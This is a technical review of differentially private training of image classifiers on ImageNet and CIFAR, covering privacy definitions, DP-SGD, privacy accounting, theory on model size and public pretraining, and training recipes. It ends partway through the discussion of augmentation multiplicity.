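# Differentially Private Image Classification on ImageNet: Accuracy, Model Size and Computing Cost

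## Differential privacy, ImageNet and the measures used here

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that the output of an algorithm that reads personal records would look nearly the same if any single record had been absent. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith defined it in 2006 for statistics drawn from databases, and the US Census Bureau applied it to the 2020 census. Machine-learning researchers apply it to training, where the output is a model. Image classifiers, neural networks that assign each picture to one of a fixed list of categories, are among the most studied cases. ImageNet, a public set of about 1.28 million labelled training photographs, is the standard large test for them. Private training on ImageNet lowers accuracy, but since 2022 researchers have recovered most of the loss with larger networks, more computation and, in the best results,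 billions of extra images that the guarantee does not cover.

### What an attacker can get out of a classifier

Training adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers, until they fit the training images. This leaves traces of individual images in the parameters. In a membership inference attack, the attacker has an image and tries to find out whether the network was trained on it. If the training set consists of images of patients with one disease, membership alone reveals the diagnosis. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker tries to recover a training image. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, gave the attacker every training image but one and rebuilt missing images from a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes.

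The apparent danger of membership inference depends on how attacks are scored. The simplest attack checks the network's loss on an image, which tends to be lower for images from the training set. In *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (2025), this method reaches 70% balanced accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 89% on CIFAR-100, a similar benchmark with a hundred classes. But when limited to one false accusation per thousand non-members, it finds almost no members. Stronger attacks train many comparison networks to learn how a model behaves with and without a given image in its training set. They rely on knowing how the target network was built. In *ImpMIA* (2025), one of them, LiRA, finds only 0.17% of CIFAR-10 members with no false accusations when the attacker lacks that knowledge. A new attack in the same paper needs no comparison networks and does considerably better in those conditions. The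 failure of one attack is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, whereas differential privacy limits the success of every attack, including those not yet invented.

### The definition

Two datasets are neighbours if one is a copy of the other with a single record added or removed. For Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, whose training method most private deep learning still uses, the record is one image with its label. A randomized algorithm A satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outcomes,

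Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The set S can stand for any statement about the finished model, such as that it gives a certain photograph a 90% chance of showing a dolphin. Adding or removing one training image can change the probability that the statement is true by at most a factor of e^ε, plus δ. The pair (ε, δ) is the privacy budget, and smaller values mean stronger privacy. If both were zero, the model could not depend on the data at all. At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, and at ε = 8 it is nearly 3,000.

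Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, warn that some authors define neighbours by replacing a record instead of adding or removing one. The same ε then gives a guarantee roughly twice as strong, so comparing two values of ε requires checking which definition each uses. The guarantee also covers each record, here a single image, so a person who appears in many photographs gets weaker protection than the stated ε.

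The δ term allows the ε bound to fail with a small probability. The usual advice is to set δ far below 1/n for a dataset of n records, to guard against a worst-case algorithm that reveals each record with probability δ and so exposes δn records on average. *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (De, Berrada and colleagues, 2022) uses δ = 8 × 10⁻⁷ for ImageNet. With 1.28 million images, δn is about one, so δ is about 1/n rather than far below it. However, the paper's algorithm is not this worst case, because it uses Gaussian noise. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that a Gaussian mechanism does not fail catastrophically, since a somewhat larger finite ε still holds for any smaller δ.

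### How much protection is ε = 8?

Values of ε in image classification range from about 1 to 10, and most of the headline ImageNet results use ε = 8. *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (2025) objects that the inventors of differential privacy regard ε ≤ 1 as safe, and that the guarantee stops meaning much when ε is large. The objection looks strong against an attacker who knows the entire training set except whether it includes one particular photograph, and who starts out at 50% confidence. The definition alone allows this attacker to guess correctly up to e^ε/(e^ε + 1) of the time, which is 99.97% at ε = 8. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (Berrada, De and colleagues, 2023) accepts that the constraint is "nearly vacuous" in this case.

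Berrada and colleagues also interpret the guarantee using an attacker who knows less to begin with. This attacker also has every training image but one, and has narrowed the missing image down to K equally likely candidates. At ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the model does not let the attacker pick the right candidate more than half the time unless side knowledge has already cut the list to fewer than 18. For comparison, they note that an attacker who knows only the year of a person's birth still faces 365 possible dates. Under this interpretation, ε = 8 gives meaningful protection, but the attacker may still learn from the model, since going from a 1-in-18 guess to an even chance is a ninefold gain.

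The first attacker is also weaker than the 99.97% implies, because a single (ε, δ) pair describes the effect of the noise only loosely. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) measured how loosely for a run by De and colleagues that reached 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. The pair alone would allow an attacker who wrongly accuses 10% of non-members to catch up to 99.95% of members, but the full analysis lowers that limit to 61%. The paper expresses the full analysis in one number, μ, which is 1.57 for this run. Attacking the model is at least as hard as deciding whether a single draw came from a normal distribution centred on 0 or from one centred on μ, both with standard deviation 1.

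The same number, μ = 1.57, can be used to check the result for 18 candidates. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025) proved in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* that the curve that limits membership inference also limits reconstruction. An attacker's chance of success is at most the true-positive rate on that curve where the false-positive rate equals the chance of guessing correctly without the model. For 18 candidates, the chance of guessing correctly is 5.6%, and the curve gives a limit of about 49%. This agrees with the result of Berrada and colleagues, who used a different method, developed by Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023) in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*.

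A large reported ε can therefore correspond to a tolerable guarantee. In *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026) found that the noise in the US census redistricting data, published with ε = 19.61, protects as well as a pure guarantee (δ = 0) with ε = 2.94 against an attacker limited to 5% false positives. A small ε can also come with a weak guarantee if δ is large. Gomez and colleagues show that a Gaussian mechanism with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ is more private than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. De and colleagues report both their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results at ε = 8 but with different values of δ, so ε = 8 does not mean quite the same thing in each.

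### One step of DP-SGD

Ordinary training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step, SGD takes a batch of images, calculates the gradient, which shows how to change each parameter to lower the loss, and adjusts the parameters slightly in that direction. It repeats this thousands of times. DP-SGD, the version by Abadi and colleagues, limits how much any one image can contribute to each update and adds noise to mask the contribution that remains.

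1. Sample a batch by including each of the N training images independently with probability B/N, so that the batch holds B images on average.
2. Compute a separate gradient gᵢ for every image in the batch. Ordinary SGD needs only the average.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C, by multiplying it by min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖). Short gradients stay as they are.
4. Add up the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
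5. Divide by B, multiply by the learning rate η, and subtract the result from the parameters.

Take a toy model with two parameters, C = 1, σ = 1, η = 0.1 and a batch of three images.

| Image | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| 2 | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0) |
| 3 | (0, −2) | 2 | (0, −1) |

The clipped gradients add up to (1.2, −0.2). If the noise is (0.5, −0.8), the noisy sum is (1.7, −1.0). Its average over the three images is about (0.57, −0.33), and the parameters change by (−0.057, +0.033).

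Removing image 1 changes the clipped sum by (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length 1, which is the most any image can change it. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate, so someone who sees only the noisy sum cannot tell with any confidence whether image 1 was included. Without clipping, the change would have had length 5, and an unusual image could have changed the sum by any amount.

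The example also shows how privacy can distort an update. The raw gradients add up to (3.6, 2.0), so ordinary SGD would lower the second parameter, but the private step raises it. Part of that error comes from noise and the rest from clipping, which shrank image 1's large gradient and let image 3's dominate the second coordinate. A larger batch does not remove the clipping error, but it makes the noise smaller relative to the gradient sum. For example, 3,000 images in the same proportions would give a clipped sum of (1,200, −200), with noise still around 1 per coordinate. Very large batches are therefore attractive in private training, but they use each image more often, which uses up the privacy budget faster.

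### Composition, post-processing and the accountant

A single noisy step reveals little, but training takes thousands of steps, and the privacy losses accumulate. Composition is the rule for adding them up. In its basic form, it sums the ε and δ of every private algorithm run on the same data, so ten thousand steps at ε = 0.01 each would give a useless ε = 100. Better composition theorems give much smaller totals, as the accountant below shows. The rule applies to everything a researcher does with the sensitive images, including trial runs, so training fifty models to find the best learning rate counts as using the data fifty times. De and colleagues say they leave this tuning out of their privacy accounting, so their ε = 8 covers only the final run.

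Differential privacy is preserved under post-processing, which means that no computation on an (ε, δ)-differentially private result can weaken its guarantee unless it uses the sensitive data again. DP-SGD uses the training images only to compute noisy sums, and it computes every parameter update from those sums, so protecting the sums protects the whole network. The owner can then publish the weights, compress them or answer unlimited queries without further privacy loss. Because composition already accounts for every training step, the owner can also publish all the intermediate models.

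The privacy accountant calculates ε for a training plan from the noise multiplier σ, the sampling rate B/N, the number of steps T and a chosen δ. Abadi and colleagues built the first one tailored to DP-SGD. It bounds the moments of the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of the ratio between an outcome's probabilities under two neighbouring datasets. It adds up these bounds over all the steps, then converts the total to ε. For 10,000 steps with 1% of the data in each batch, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, it gives ε ≈ 1.26, compared with 9.34 from the best earlier theorem. The algorithm and the noise are the same in both cases, so the improvement comes entirely from a tighter proof. Researchers mostly fix ε and use the accountant to solve for the noise. Berrada and colleagues give the rough rule that ε grows with B√T/(σN), so doubling the batch size or quadrupling the number of steps doubles ε.

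In *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2025) ask researchers to state which accountant they used, because a tighter one lowers ε without changing the model. The sampling used in training also has to match the sampling assumed in the privacy proof. Abadi and colleagues assumed independent sampling in their analysis, but said that in practice one shuffles the data and splits it into batches for efficiency.

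### ImageNet as a stand-in for sensitive images

ImageNet sorts its training photographs into 1,000 classes, such as "car", "dolphin" and "ocean liner". Success is usually measured by top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the network's first guess is correct. The photographs are already public, so private training on them protects nobody. Researchers use them as a stand-in for secret data because outsiders could not download a real hospital archive to repeat the experiment or attack the result. ImageNet also has years of strong non-private results, so researchers can see how much accuracy is lost when training is private. Mokhtari and colleagues recommend keeping it for that reason, as a test of private training without outside data. They doubt that it predicts performance on medical images, which look quite different and where privacy matters more.

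Accuracies on ImageNet come from three settings, and confusing them can lead to misreading the results. Private training from scratch starts from random weights and uses only the protected images. Private fine-tuning starts from a network already trained without privacy on other images, which the researchers treat as public, and adapts it to ImageNet with DP-SGD or another private method. The privacy guarantee then covers only the ImageNet images. Ordinary training has no privacy guarantee and may include pretraining.

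| Setting | Network | Pretraining images | Top-1 accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, ε = 8 | NF-ResNet-50 | none | 32.4% | De and colleagues |
| Private fine-tuning, ε = 8 | NFNet-F3 | JFT-4B | 86.7% | De and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning without privacy | NFNet-F3 | JFT-4B | 88.5% | De and colleagues |
| Ordinary training | ResNet-50 | none | 77% | Berrada and colleagues |

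JFT-4B is Google's unreleased collection of about four billion labelled images from public web pages. Two comparisons in the table are fair. The second and third rows show the same pretrained network, which loses 1.8 points to privacy. The first and last rows show two similar networks trained without outside data, which are some 45 points apart. Comparing the second row with the last would wrongly suggest that privacy improves accuracy. Berrada and colleagues do compare their private 86.8% at ε = 1 with ResNet-50's 77%. This shows that the private model is good enough to be useful, but its advantage comes from the larger network and its four billion extra images.

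Matching accuracies can also be misleading. Berrada and colleagues later reached 88.5% with privacy at ε = 8, the same accuracy De and colleagues had reached without privacy. But the later network, NFNet-F7+, is almost four times the size of the earlier one and scores 1.4 points higher without privacy. In the limiting case, a network that can classify ImageNet's test images without training on the protected images has ε = 0 with respect to them, however many web images it has trained on.

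### Parameters and FLOPs

A network's size is its number of parameters. In Berrada and colleagues' experiments, NFNet-F0 has 72 million, NFNet-F3 255 million and NFNet-F7+ 947 million. The number trained privately can be far smaller. In last-layer training, researchers freeze the pretrained network and privately train only the final classifier, which turns the network's internal description of an image into scores for the 1,000 classes. If that description consists of 2,000 numbers, the final layer has 2,000 × 1,000 weights and 1,000 offsets, about two million parameters, regardless of the size of the frozen part. The memory and computation the finished model needs depend on its total number of parameters. Each privately trained parameter adds a coordinate that receives noise, so the overall size of the noise grows with the number of parameters trained privately.

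Computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. (FLOPS with a capital S usually means operations per second, the speed of a chip.) Most of a network's work consists of multiply-adds, which multiply an input by a weight and add the product to a running total. Some researchers count a multiply-add as one operation and others as two, so published figures for the same network can differ by a factor of two. The final layer above requires two million FLOPs per image by the first convention and four million by the second.

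Published FLOP counts usually refer to one forward pass on a single image. Training takes about three times as many FLOPs per image, because computing the gradients takes roughly twice the work of the forward pass. A network that needs 10 billion FLOPs for a forward pass uses about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs to train for 1,000 steps on batches of 16,384. Training on several altered copies of each image multiplies that total by the number of copies.

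## What theory predicts about privacy noise in large models

For years, many privacy researchers expected large networks to do badly under DP-SGD, because the algorithm adds noise to every weight it trains. Clipping caps each image's contribution at the same length however large the network is, so extra weights add noise but no signal. De and colleagues trace this expectation to several research groups, which responded by designing small networks or by reducing the number of dimensions in each update. The arithmetic is correct, but it does not explain why large pretrained networks do well, and theorists have since found several ways the conclusion can fail.

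### Noise grows with the square root of the number of weights

After DP-SGD divides its noisy sum by the batch size B, each coordinate of the averaged update carries noise with a standard deviation of about σC/B. The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. With d privately trained weights, the noise therefore has a length of about

(σC/B) × √d.

Four times as many weights double it. The average of the clipped gradients, by contrast, can never be longer than C.

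For their largest last-layer runs on ImageNet, De and colleagues used a batch of 262,144 images and clipping length C = 1. The run at ε = 8 with the NF-ResNet-200 network used a noise multiplier of σ = 9.1, so the noise on each coordinate was 9.1/262,144 ≈ 0.000035. The first row of the table gives the noise length for a final layer. The other two rows are hypothetical and give the noise length for training every weight of two larger networks with the same batch and σ.

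| Privately trained weights | Example | Noise length |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | final layer, 2,000 inputs and 1,000 classes | 0.05 |
| 255 million | all of NFNet-F3 | 0.55 |
| 947 million | all of NFNet-F7+ | 1.07 |

The average gradient reaches length 1 only if every image's gradient is at least that long and all of them point the same way. Real gradients partly cancel, so the true comparison is less favourable than the one in the table. Shanmugam, Barnes and Taylor (2026), in *Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale*, measured both lengths for a network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 at ε = 4. With a batch of 256 and σ = 0.88, the noise was 5.71 long and the gradient 0.33. By the formula above, that noise length implies about 2.8 million weights. This is not many more than the ImageNet final layer has, yet the noise is over a hundred times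 longer than that layer's, so noise length must also depend heavily on something besides the number of weights.

### The privacy budget of the same run

The other factor is how much noise per coordinate the privacy guarantee requires. The rule from Berrada and colleagues that ε grows with B√T/(σN) gives a starting point. The ImageNet run took T = 4,000 steps over N = 1.27 million images, so

262,144 × √4,000 / (9.1 × 1,270,000) ≈ 1.43.

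De and colleagues report ε = 8, more than five times as much. The rule leaves out δ, which was 8 × 10⁻⁷ in this run. Sander, Stock and Sablayrolles (2022), in *TAN Without a Burn*, supply the missing factor with the approximation

ε ≈ η² + 2η√(ln(1/δ)),

where η is B√T/(σN) divided by √2. Here η is about 1.01 and √(ln(1/δ)) about 3.75, so ε ≈ 1.03 + 7.60 ≈ 8.6. The small excess over 8 is no surprise, since Sander and colleagues offer the formula for quick estimates and use a numerical accountant with a tighter conversion for the final figure. They also warn that the formula works only while σ is above about 2. Below that, ε climbs steeply.

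When σ is large, the figure of 1.43 nearly equals μ, the single-number measure of privacy described earlier, so this ImageNet run is slightly more private than the CIFAR-10 run with μ = 1.57.

The number of weights appears nowhere in the calculation. For the same guarantee, a network with 947 million weights needs the same σ as a final layer with two million, and the cost of size falls on accuracy alone. Solving the rule for σ/B and putting the result into the noise length gives

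√(dT) / (1.43 × N)

at this privacy budget. The batch size has dropped out, because above σ ≈ 2 anyone who doubles the batch must also double σ. Doubling the dataset halves the noise. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, which goes a long way towards explaining the noise that Shanmugam and colleagues measured. Fewer steps also reduce the noise in each step, but they leave fewer steps in which to learn.

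Tramèr and Boneh proposed more data as one of two remedies in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)* (2020). They also argued that batch size hardly matters if the number of passes through the data stays fixed and the learning rate rises in proportion to batch size. De and colleagues later found that the best learning rate rises in proportion only up to a certain batch size. Larger batches than that still raised accuracy but needed more passes through the data.

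### Why the length of the noise can mislead

Comparing the length of the noise with the length of the gradient counts every direction equally, although only some directions matter for learning. In the ImageNet run, the noise along any single direction has a standard deviation of 0.000035, whether the network has two million weights or 947 million. If the average gradient were 0.01 long and the noise 1.07 long, the noise would be about a hundred times longer than the gradient. But along the gradient's own direction, the gradient would be almost 300 times the standard deviation of the noise. Nearly all the noise would push the weights at right angles to the direction of improvement.

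Noise at right angles to the gradient raises the loss in directions where the loss curves upwards. *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) cites a result in which the error depends on the total curvature over all directions instead of the number of weights. If the loss is nearly flat in most directions, the error from adding noise to a billion weights need not be much larger than from adding it to a million.

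One experiment by De and colleagues is more consistent with this picture than with the pessimistic argument. They compared training only the last layer with training the whole pretrained network, using a batch of only 1,024 and σ = 0.6, which makes the noise per coordinate 17 times larger than in the run above. In a network of 20 million weights, the noise added at every step would have a norm of 2.6, while the average gradient would have a norm of at most 1. Yet training the whole network did only slightly worse than training the last layer.

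Li and colleagues tested how many gradient directions matter in private fine-tuning. They privately fine-tuned about seven million weights of DistilRoBERTa, a small language model, to classify the sentiment of film reviews. At ε = 8 it reached about 90% accuracy, against 92% without privacy. They collected 2,000 average gradients during training, before noise was added, and computed the main directions in which these gradients varied. Then they repeated the training and kept only the part of each gradient that lay along the top 10, 20 or 100 directions, while still adding noise to all seven million coordinates. With 100 directions, the model recovered its original accuracy. The experiment explains why private fine-tuning works, but it is not a private method, because the 100 directions come from gradients without noise. It also covers only one language model and one task.

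### The recovery condition

Shanmugam and colleagues found the same concentration in image classifiers and asked when the useful directions can still be detected under the noise. They treat the gradient of one layer as a matrix G with m rows and n columns. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. In one convolutional layer at the start of training on CIFAR-10, a few patterns held most of the strength. The effective rank, a measure of how many patterns share the strength, was 6, and adding the privacy noise raised it to 483.

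The noise is long in total, but it has no strong pattern of its own. Its total length is about (σC/B)√(mn), while its strongest pattern has a strength of only about (σC/B)(√m + √n). A classical theorem by Per-Åke Wedin bounds the angle θ between the strongest pattern of the clean gradient and that of the noisy one:

sin θ ≤ (strength of the noise) / (s₁ − s₂),

where s₁ and s₂ are the two largest singular values of the clean gradient. Requiring the right-hand side to be below 1 gives the recovery condition,

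B > σC(√m + √n) / (s₁ − s₂).

The paper's figures for ResNet-18, a standard network, illustrate this. Its deepest convolutions have gradient matrices of 512 by 4,608, with a gap s₁ − s₂ of about 0.27. At a batch size of 256 with σ = 0.88, the condition fails because it requires a batch of at least 295. At a batch size of 512 with σ = 1.08, it holds because the required minimum is 362. The noise on that layer then has a length of about 3.2, 12 times the gap, but its strongest pattern has a strength of 0.19, which is smaller than the gap.

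The condition is meant to predict when spectral orthogonalization helps. This technique sets all the singular values of the noisy gradient to 1 and keeps the patterns. It doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee because it is post-processing. The update keeps its direction if the leading patterns have survived the noise, and is close to random otherwise. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 4, the technique was about as accurate as DP-SGD at a batch size of 256 (39.0% against 39.4%) but more accurate at 4,096 (48.7% against 39.3%). This baseline is weak, since De and colleagues reached 71.9% at the same ε with the same architecture and a better training recipe. When models were trained from scratch on ImageNet, the gain was under three percentage points.

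The condition is less precise than its formula suggests. At the threshold, Wedin's bound allows any angle, and it guarantees a θ under 20 degrees only with a batch three times larger. The paper calls the condition necessary, but the theorem shows only that it is sufficient to limit the angle. In the paper's simulations for CIFAR-10, the leading pattern already survived well at a batch of 256, with a cosine similarity of 0.90. Recovering the leading pattern also doesn't guarantee better accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the cosine similarity exceeded 0.99 at a batch of 4,096, yet DP-SGD was still slightly more accurate, because orthogonalization also scales up the patterns that contain only noise.

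One measurement also conflicts with the paper's definitions. The average clipped gradient cannot be longer than the clipping length of 1, but the paper lists a length of 1.76 at a batch size of 4,096. The signal-to-noise ratio at that batch size, listed as 1.75, should therefore be about 1 at most.

### Error bounds that do not depend on dimension

The pessimistic view also rests on theorems about convex problems, whose loss surface is a single bowl with no separate valleys. Suppose that n examples each have a gradient of length at most G, and that the d weights must stay inside a region of diameter R. The best private algorithm then ends above the lowest possible loss by an amount proportional to

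G × R × √(d ln(1/δ)) / (εn)

in the worst case. Theorists have proved this both as an upper and as a lower bound, so no cleverer algorithm avoids it. Going from two million weights to 947 million makes it 22 times larger.

Li and colleagues proved a bound without d by adding one assumption and dropping another. They allow the weights to move anywhere, with a mild pull back towards the starting point. They also assume that the gradient of the average loss fades quickly outside a few directions. Let G_k be the greatest length that remains after removing the gradient's part along the best k directions. If G_k falls at least as fast as G₀/k^c for some c above ½, DP-SGD ends above the lowest loss by at most an amount proportional to

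G₀ × D × (√(ln(1/δ)) / (εn))^(2c/(1+2c)),

where D is the distance from the starting point to the solution. At c = 1 the exponent is ⅔, so eight times as much data cuts the bound to a quarter, whatever the number of weights. In an artificial problem that meets the convexity assumption, the error grew with the number of dimensions when all directions mattered equally. It stayed almost flat when their importance decayed.

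The proof only works without the fixed region. The lower bound for a bounded region holds even when all the gradients lie in a few directions, so concentrated gradients alone do not remove the dependence on d.

It is also unclear whether real gradients decay fast enough. The theorem requires the combined length left over after k directions, not just each singular value, to fall faster than k^(−0.5). In the DistilRoBERTa experiment, the singular values of the collected gradients fell roughly as k^(−0.6), which implies that the leftover length falls only as about k^(−0.1), far too slowly. Li and colleagues say that the experiment does not completely validate their condition.

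### Why public pretraining helps

The convex theory fits last-layer training best. The frozen network always gives an image the same features, and training a linear classifier on fixed features with the usual loss is a convex problem. Good features also reduce the number of directions the gradients occupy. If the 2,000 features of ImageNet photographs varied in only 50 directions, the gradients of the final layer would occupy at most 50,000 of its two million dimensions. Tramèr and Boneh showed that features can help even without pretraining. Their linear model, trained privately on handcrafted features, reached 60.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, ahead of the deep networks of De and colleagues. But fixed features also limit accuracy. The linear model reaches only 71% without privacy, and the deep networks exceed that by ε = 4.

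Pretraining matters much more under privacy. In one text-generation task, it raised the score by 3.7 points without privacy and by 38.9 points at ε = 8. Better features do not explain this difference, because they help ordinary training too. *Why Is Public Pretraining Necessary for Private Model Training?* (Ganesh, Haghifam and colleagues, 2023) proposes that training has two phases. The weights first have to reach a good basin, a valley in the loss surface, and then descend to the bottom of it. Near a random starting point, the gradient towards the right basin can be weak, and privacy noise can push the weights into a worse one. Pretraining on public data can bring the weights to a good basin without noise, and training on private data can then move them to the bottom.

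They prove that such problems exist by constructing one. It has a large block of p⁴ weights and a small block of p weights. The small block affects the loss only once the large block has reached the right region. There are p public examples and p² private ones, with ε = 1. For p = 100, that means 100 million weights in the large block, 100 public examples and 10,000 private examples. Ignoring constants, the errors are:

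| Block | Public data only | Private data only |
|---|---|---|
| Large (100 million weights) | 0.01 | 1 |
| Small (100 weights, error counted 100-fold) | 1 | 0.01 |

By the square-root-of-dimension argument, the private error on the large block grows with d/(εn)², which here is 10⁸/10⁸ = 1. The 100 public examples are too few to learn the small block. Public pretraining followed by private fine-tuning learns both blocks, with a final error of about 0.01.

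Public data is necessary only at these sample sizes. Ganesh and colleagues point out that p⁵ private examples, ten billion for p = 100, would solve the problem without it. They also prove a version in which the public data comes from a different distribution and no amount of it is enough alone. The public examples in that version still carry the right information about the large block, which is the part that private training cannot learn. The basins are not essential, because Ganesh and colleagues obtain a similar separation for a convex loss when the weights must stay in a bounded region.

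Their experiments partly support the two-phase account. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and split 200 passes over 2,000 public images in different ways between the periods before and after private training. Accuracy was highest when all the passes came before, although the benefit levelled off after about 100. They also tested adding less noise in either the first or the last pass of private training. At ε = 8, accuracy was 54.0% with less noise in the first pass and 52.0% with less in the last, while at ε = 1 the difference was only 0.4 points. In convex problems, by contrast, reducing noise towards the end helps more.

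They also compared three speech-recognition models: one trained without privacy, one trained privately from scratch, and one pretrained on a public tenth of the data before private training. The pretrained model ended in the same basin as the non-private one. The model trained privately from scratch ended in a different basin, with a hill of higher loss between the two. But the map of the loss surface uses 128 recordings and shows only the plane through these three models, so a path around the hill may exist outside that plane.

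### Assumptions that deep networks break

The convex bounds stop applying once DP-SGD changes any layer before the last, because the loss is then no longer convex. They also assume that no gradient exceeds a known length, so clipping never distorts the gradients. In deep networks clipping does distort them, and De and colleagues note that the clipped updates do not in general follow the slope of any differentiable function. Li and colleagues also assume that the same few directions matter everywhere on the loss surface, but their experiment examined only the path of one training run.

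The proof by Li and colleagues also requires far more computation than De and colleagues used. It takes a number of steps proportional to n² + d ln²d, each on a single example, so its running time depends on d even though its error bound does not. For ImageNet, n² alone is 1.6 trillion, about 1,500 times the number of gradients that De and colleagues computed in their 4,000 large batches.

We therefore cannot tell from theory whether to train all of a given network or only its last layer. The answer depends on curvature and on how quickly the gradients fade, which nobody knows before training, and measuring them on the sensitive images would use some of the privacy budget. In experiments by De and colleagues, training more parameters became the better choice as ε grew. The square-root argument would lead us to expect this switch, but it does not predict the ε at which it happens. When they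 fine-tuned a pretrained network on CIFAR-100, training only the last layer was more accurate at ε = 1, and training all layers was more accurate from ε = 2 upwards. When they trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, a 16-layer network was slightly more accurate than a 40-layer one at ε = 1 and less accurate at every larger ε they tried.

The bounds also omit constants, so they cannot be used to calculate a model's classification accuracy from its privacy budget. The theory of pretraining has a similar gap. Ganesh and colleagues leave open how best to use public data that is very different from the private data, and their theorems cannot be used to predict whether pretraining on web photographs would lead to the right basin for, say, chest X-rays.

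## Experiments in private training without public photographs

Between February 2022 and June 2023, the best accuracy for private training on ImageNet without any outside photographs rose from about 7% to about 39%. The later methods described below have not exceeded 39%, which is about half the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50.

### The first attempts

Replacing SGD with DP-SGD and changing little else leaves an ImageNet classifier nearly useless. In *Toward Training at ImageNet Scale with Differential Privacy* (2022), Kurakin, Song and colleagues trained two ResNets, a standard type of image network, for 10 passes through the data in batches of 1,024. They tried several learning rates at each noise level and kept the best result.

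| ε | Noise multiplier σ | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 0.56 | 3.7% | 2.4% |
| 13.2 | 0.42 | 6.9% | 5.0% |
| 71 | 0.28 | 11.3% | 7.7% |
| about 10⁷ | 0.028 | 45.7% | 44.3% |
| about 10¹⁵ | 0.0000028 | 56.4% | 58.6% |
| ordinary training | none | 58.7% | 62.1% |

Clipping accounts for little of the lost accuracy. At ε ≈ 10¹⁵ the noise is negligible, but DP-SGD still clips every gradient to length 1, and accuracy ends only two to four points below ordinary training. Noise accounts for the remaining loss of about 50 points. The larger network is less accurate than the smaller one at every ε that offers any protection, and more accurate once the noise is almost gone. Kurakin and colleagues concluded that smaller models tend to work better under privacy, which fits the square-root argument of the previous section.

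The low accuracy also came from inefficient use of the privacy budget. The noise multiplier σ was 0.42, well within the range where ε rises steeply as σ falls. The approximation by Sander and colleagues can be used to estimate ε for the same noise outside that range. For 10 passes in batches of 1,024, their η is about 0.15, which gives ε ≈ 1.1. A run with batches of about 4,900 and σ = 2 would therefore have put the same noise into each averaged gradient over the same 12,500 steps, at ε ≈ 1.1 instead of 13.2, but it would have needed almost five times as much computation.

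### Five changes tested on CIFAR-10

De and colleagues worked out most of their training recipe on CIFAR-10, where a run takes little enough computing to repeat. They started from a 40-layer Wide-ResNet, a ResNet with extra channels in each layer, and made five changes one after another at ε = 8. They trained on 45,000 images, measured accuracy on another 5,000, and tuned the learning rate and the noise multiplier. The table gives the median of five runs.

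| Change, added to all those above it | Accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: no normalization, batches of 256 | 50.8% | |
| Group normalization | 66.3% | 15.5 |
| Batches of 4,096 | 70.0% | 3.7 |
| Weight standardization | 71.2% | 1.2 |
| 16 altered copies of each image | 78.4% | 7.2 |
| Parameter averaging | 79.7% | 1.3 |

Deep networks train badly unless the values passing between layers stay in a steady range. Most image networks use batch normalization, which rescales each image's values by the mean and spread of the whole batch. It can't be used with DP-SGD because each image then alters the gradients of all the others, so clipping its own gradient no longer limits its influence. Group normalization instead takes the mean and spread within a single image, over groups of channels. Adding it gave a gain of 15.5 points, the largest in the table, partly because the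 starting network, with 40 layers and no normalization, was so weak.

The position of the normalization matters too. Sander and colleagues found that a 16-layer Wide-ResNet was clearly more accurate on CIFAR-10 with group normalization after the activation function than with the usual order, in which normalization comes first. With the usual order, training on several copies of each image did not help. The 7.2 points in the table may therefore depend on details of the network that the table does not list.

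Larger batches help mainly because they raise σ enough to avoid the extra privacy loss that occurs when σ is small. For 50,000 training images at ε = 4, Shanmugam and colleagues needed σ = 0.88 with batches of 256 and σ = 2.49 with batches of 4,096, so only the run with larger batches avoided this extra loss. De and colleagues repeatedly doubled the batch size from 256 to 16,384 on a 16-layer network, and accuracy kept improving.

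Weight standardization normalizes the weights instead of the values passing through the network. For each output channel of a convolution, it subtracts the mean of the incoming weights and divides by their standard deviation. This calculation involves no other images, so the privacy analysis stays the same. The evidence for weight standardization is the weakest of the five, since its gain of 1.2 points is about as large as the standard deviation between repeated runs (1.0).

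Ordinary training shows the network a randomly cropped or mirrored version of each photograph. Under DP-SGD, De and colleagues found that this lowered accuracy. They believe the random changes make gradients more variable, so that training needs more steps than the privacy budget allows. Their remedy, augmentation multiplicity, makes K altered copies of an image, averages the K gradients, and clips the average:

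clip( (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K) / K ).

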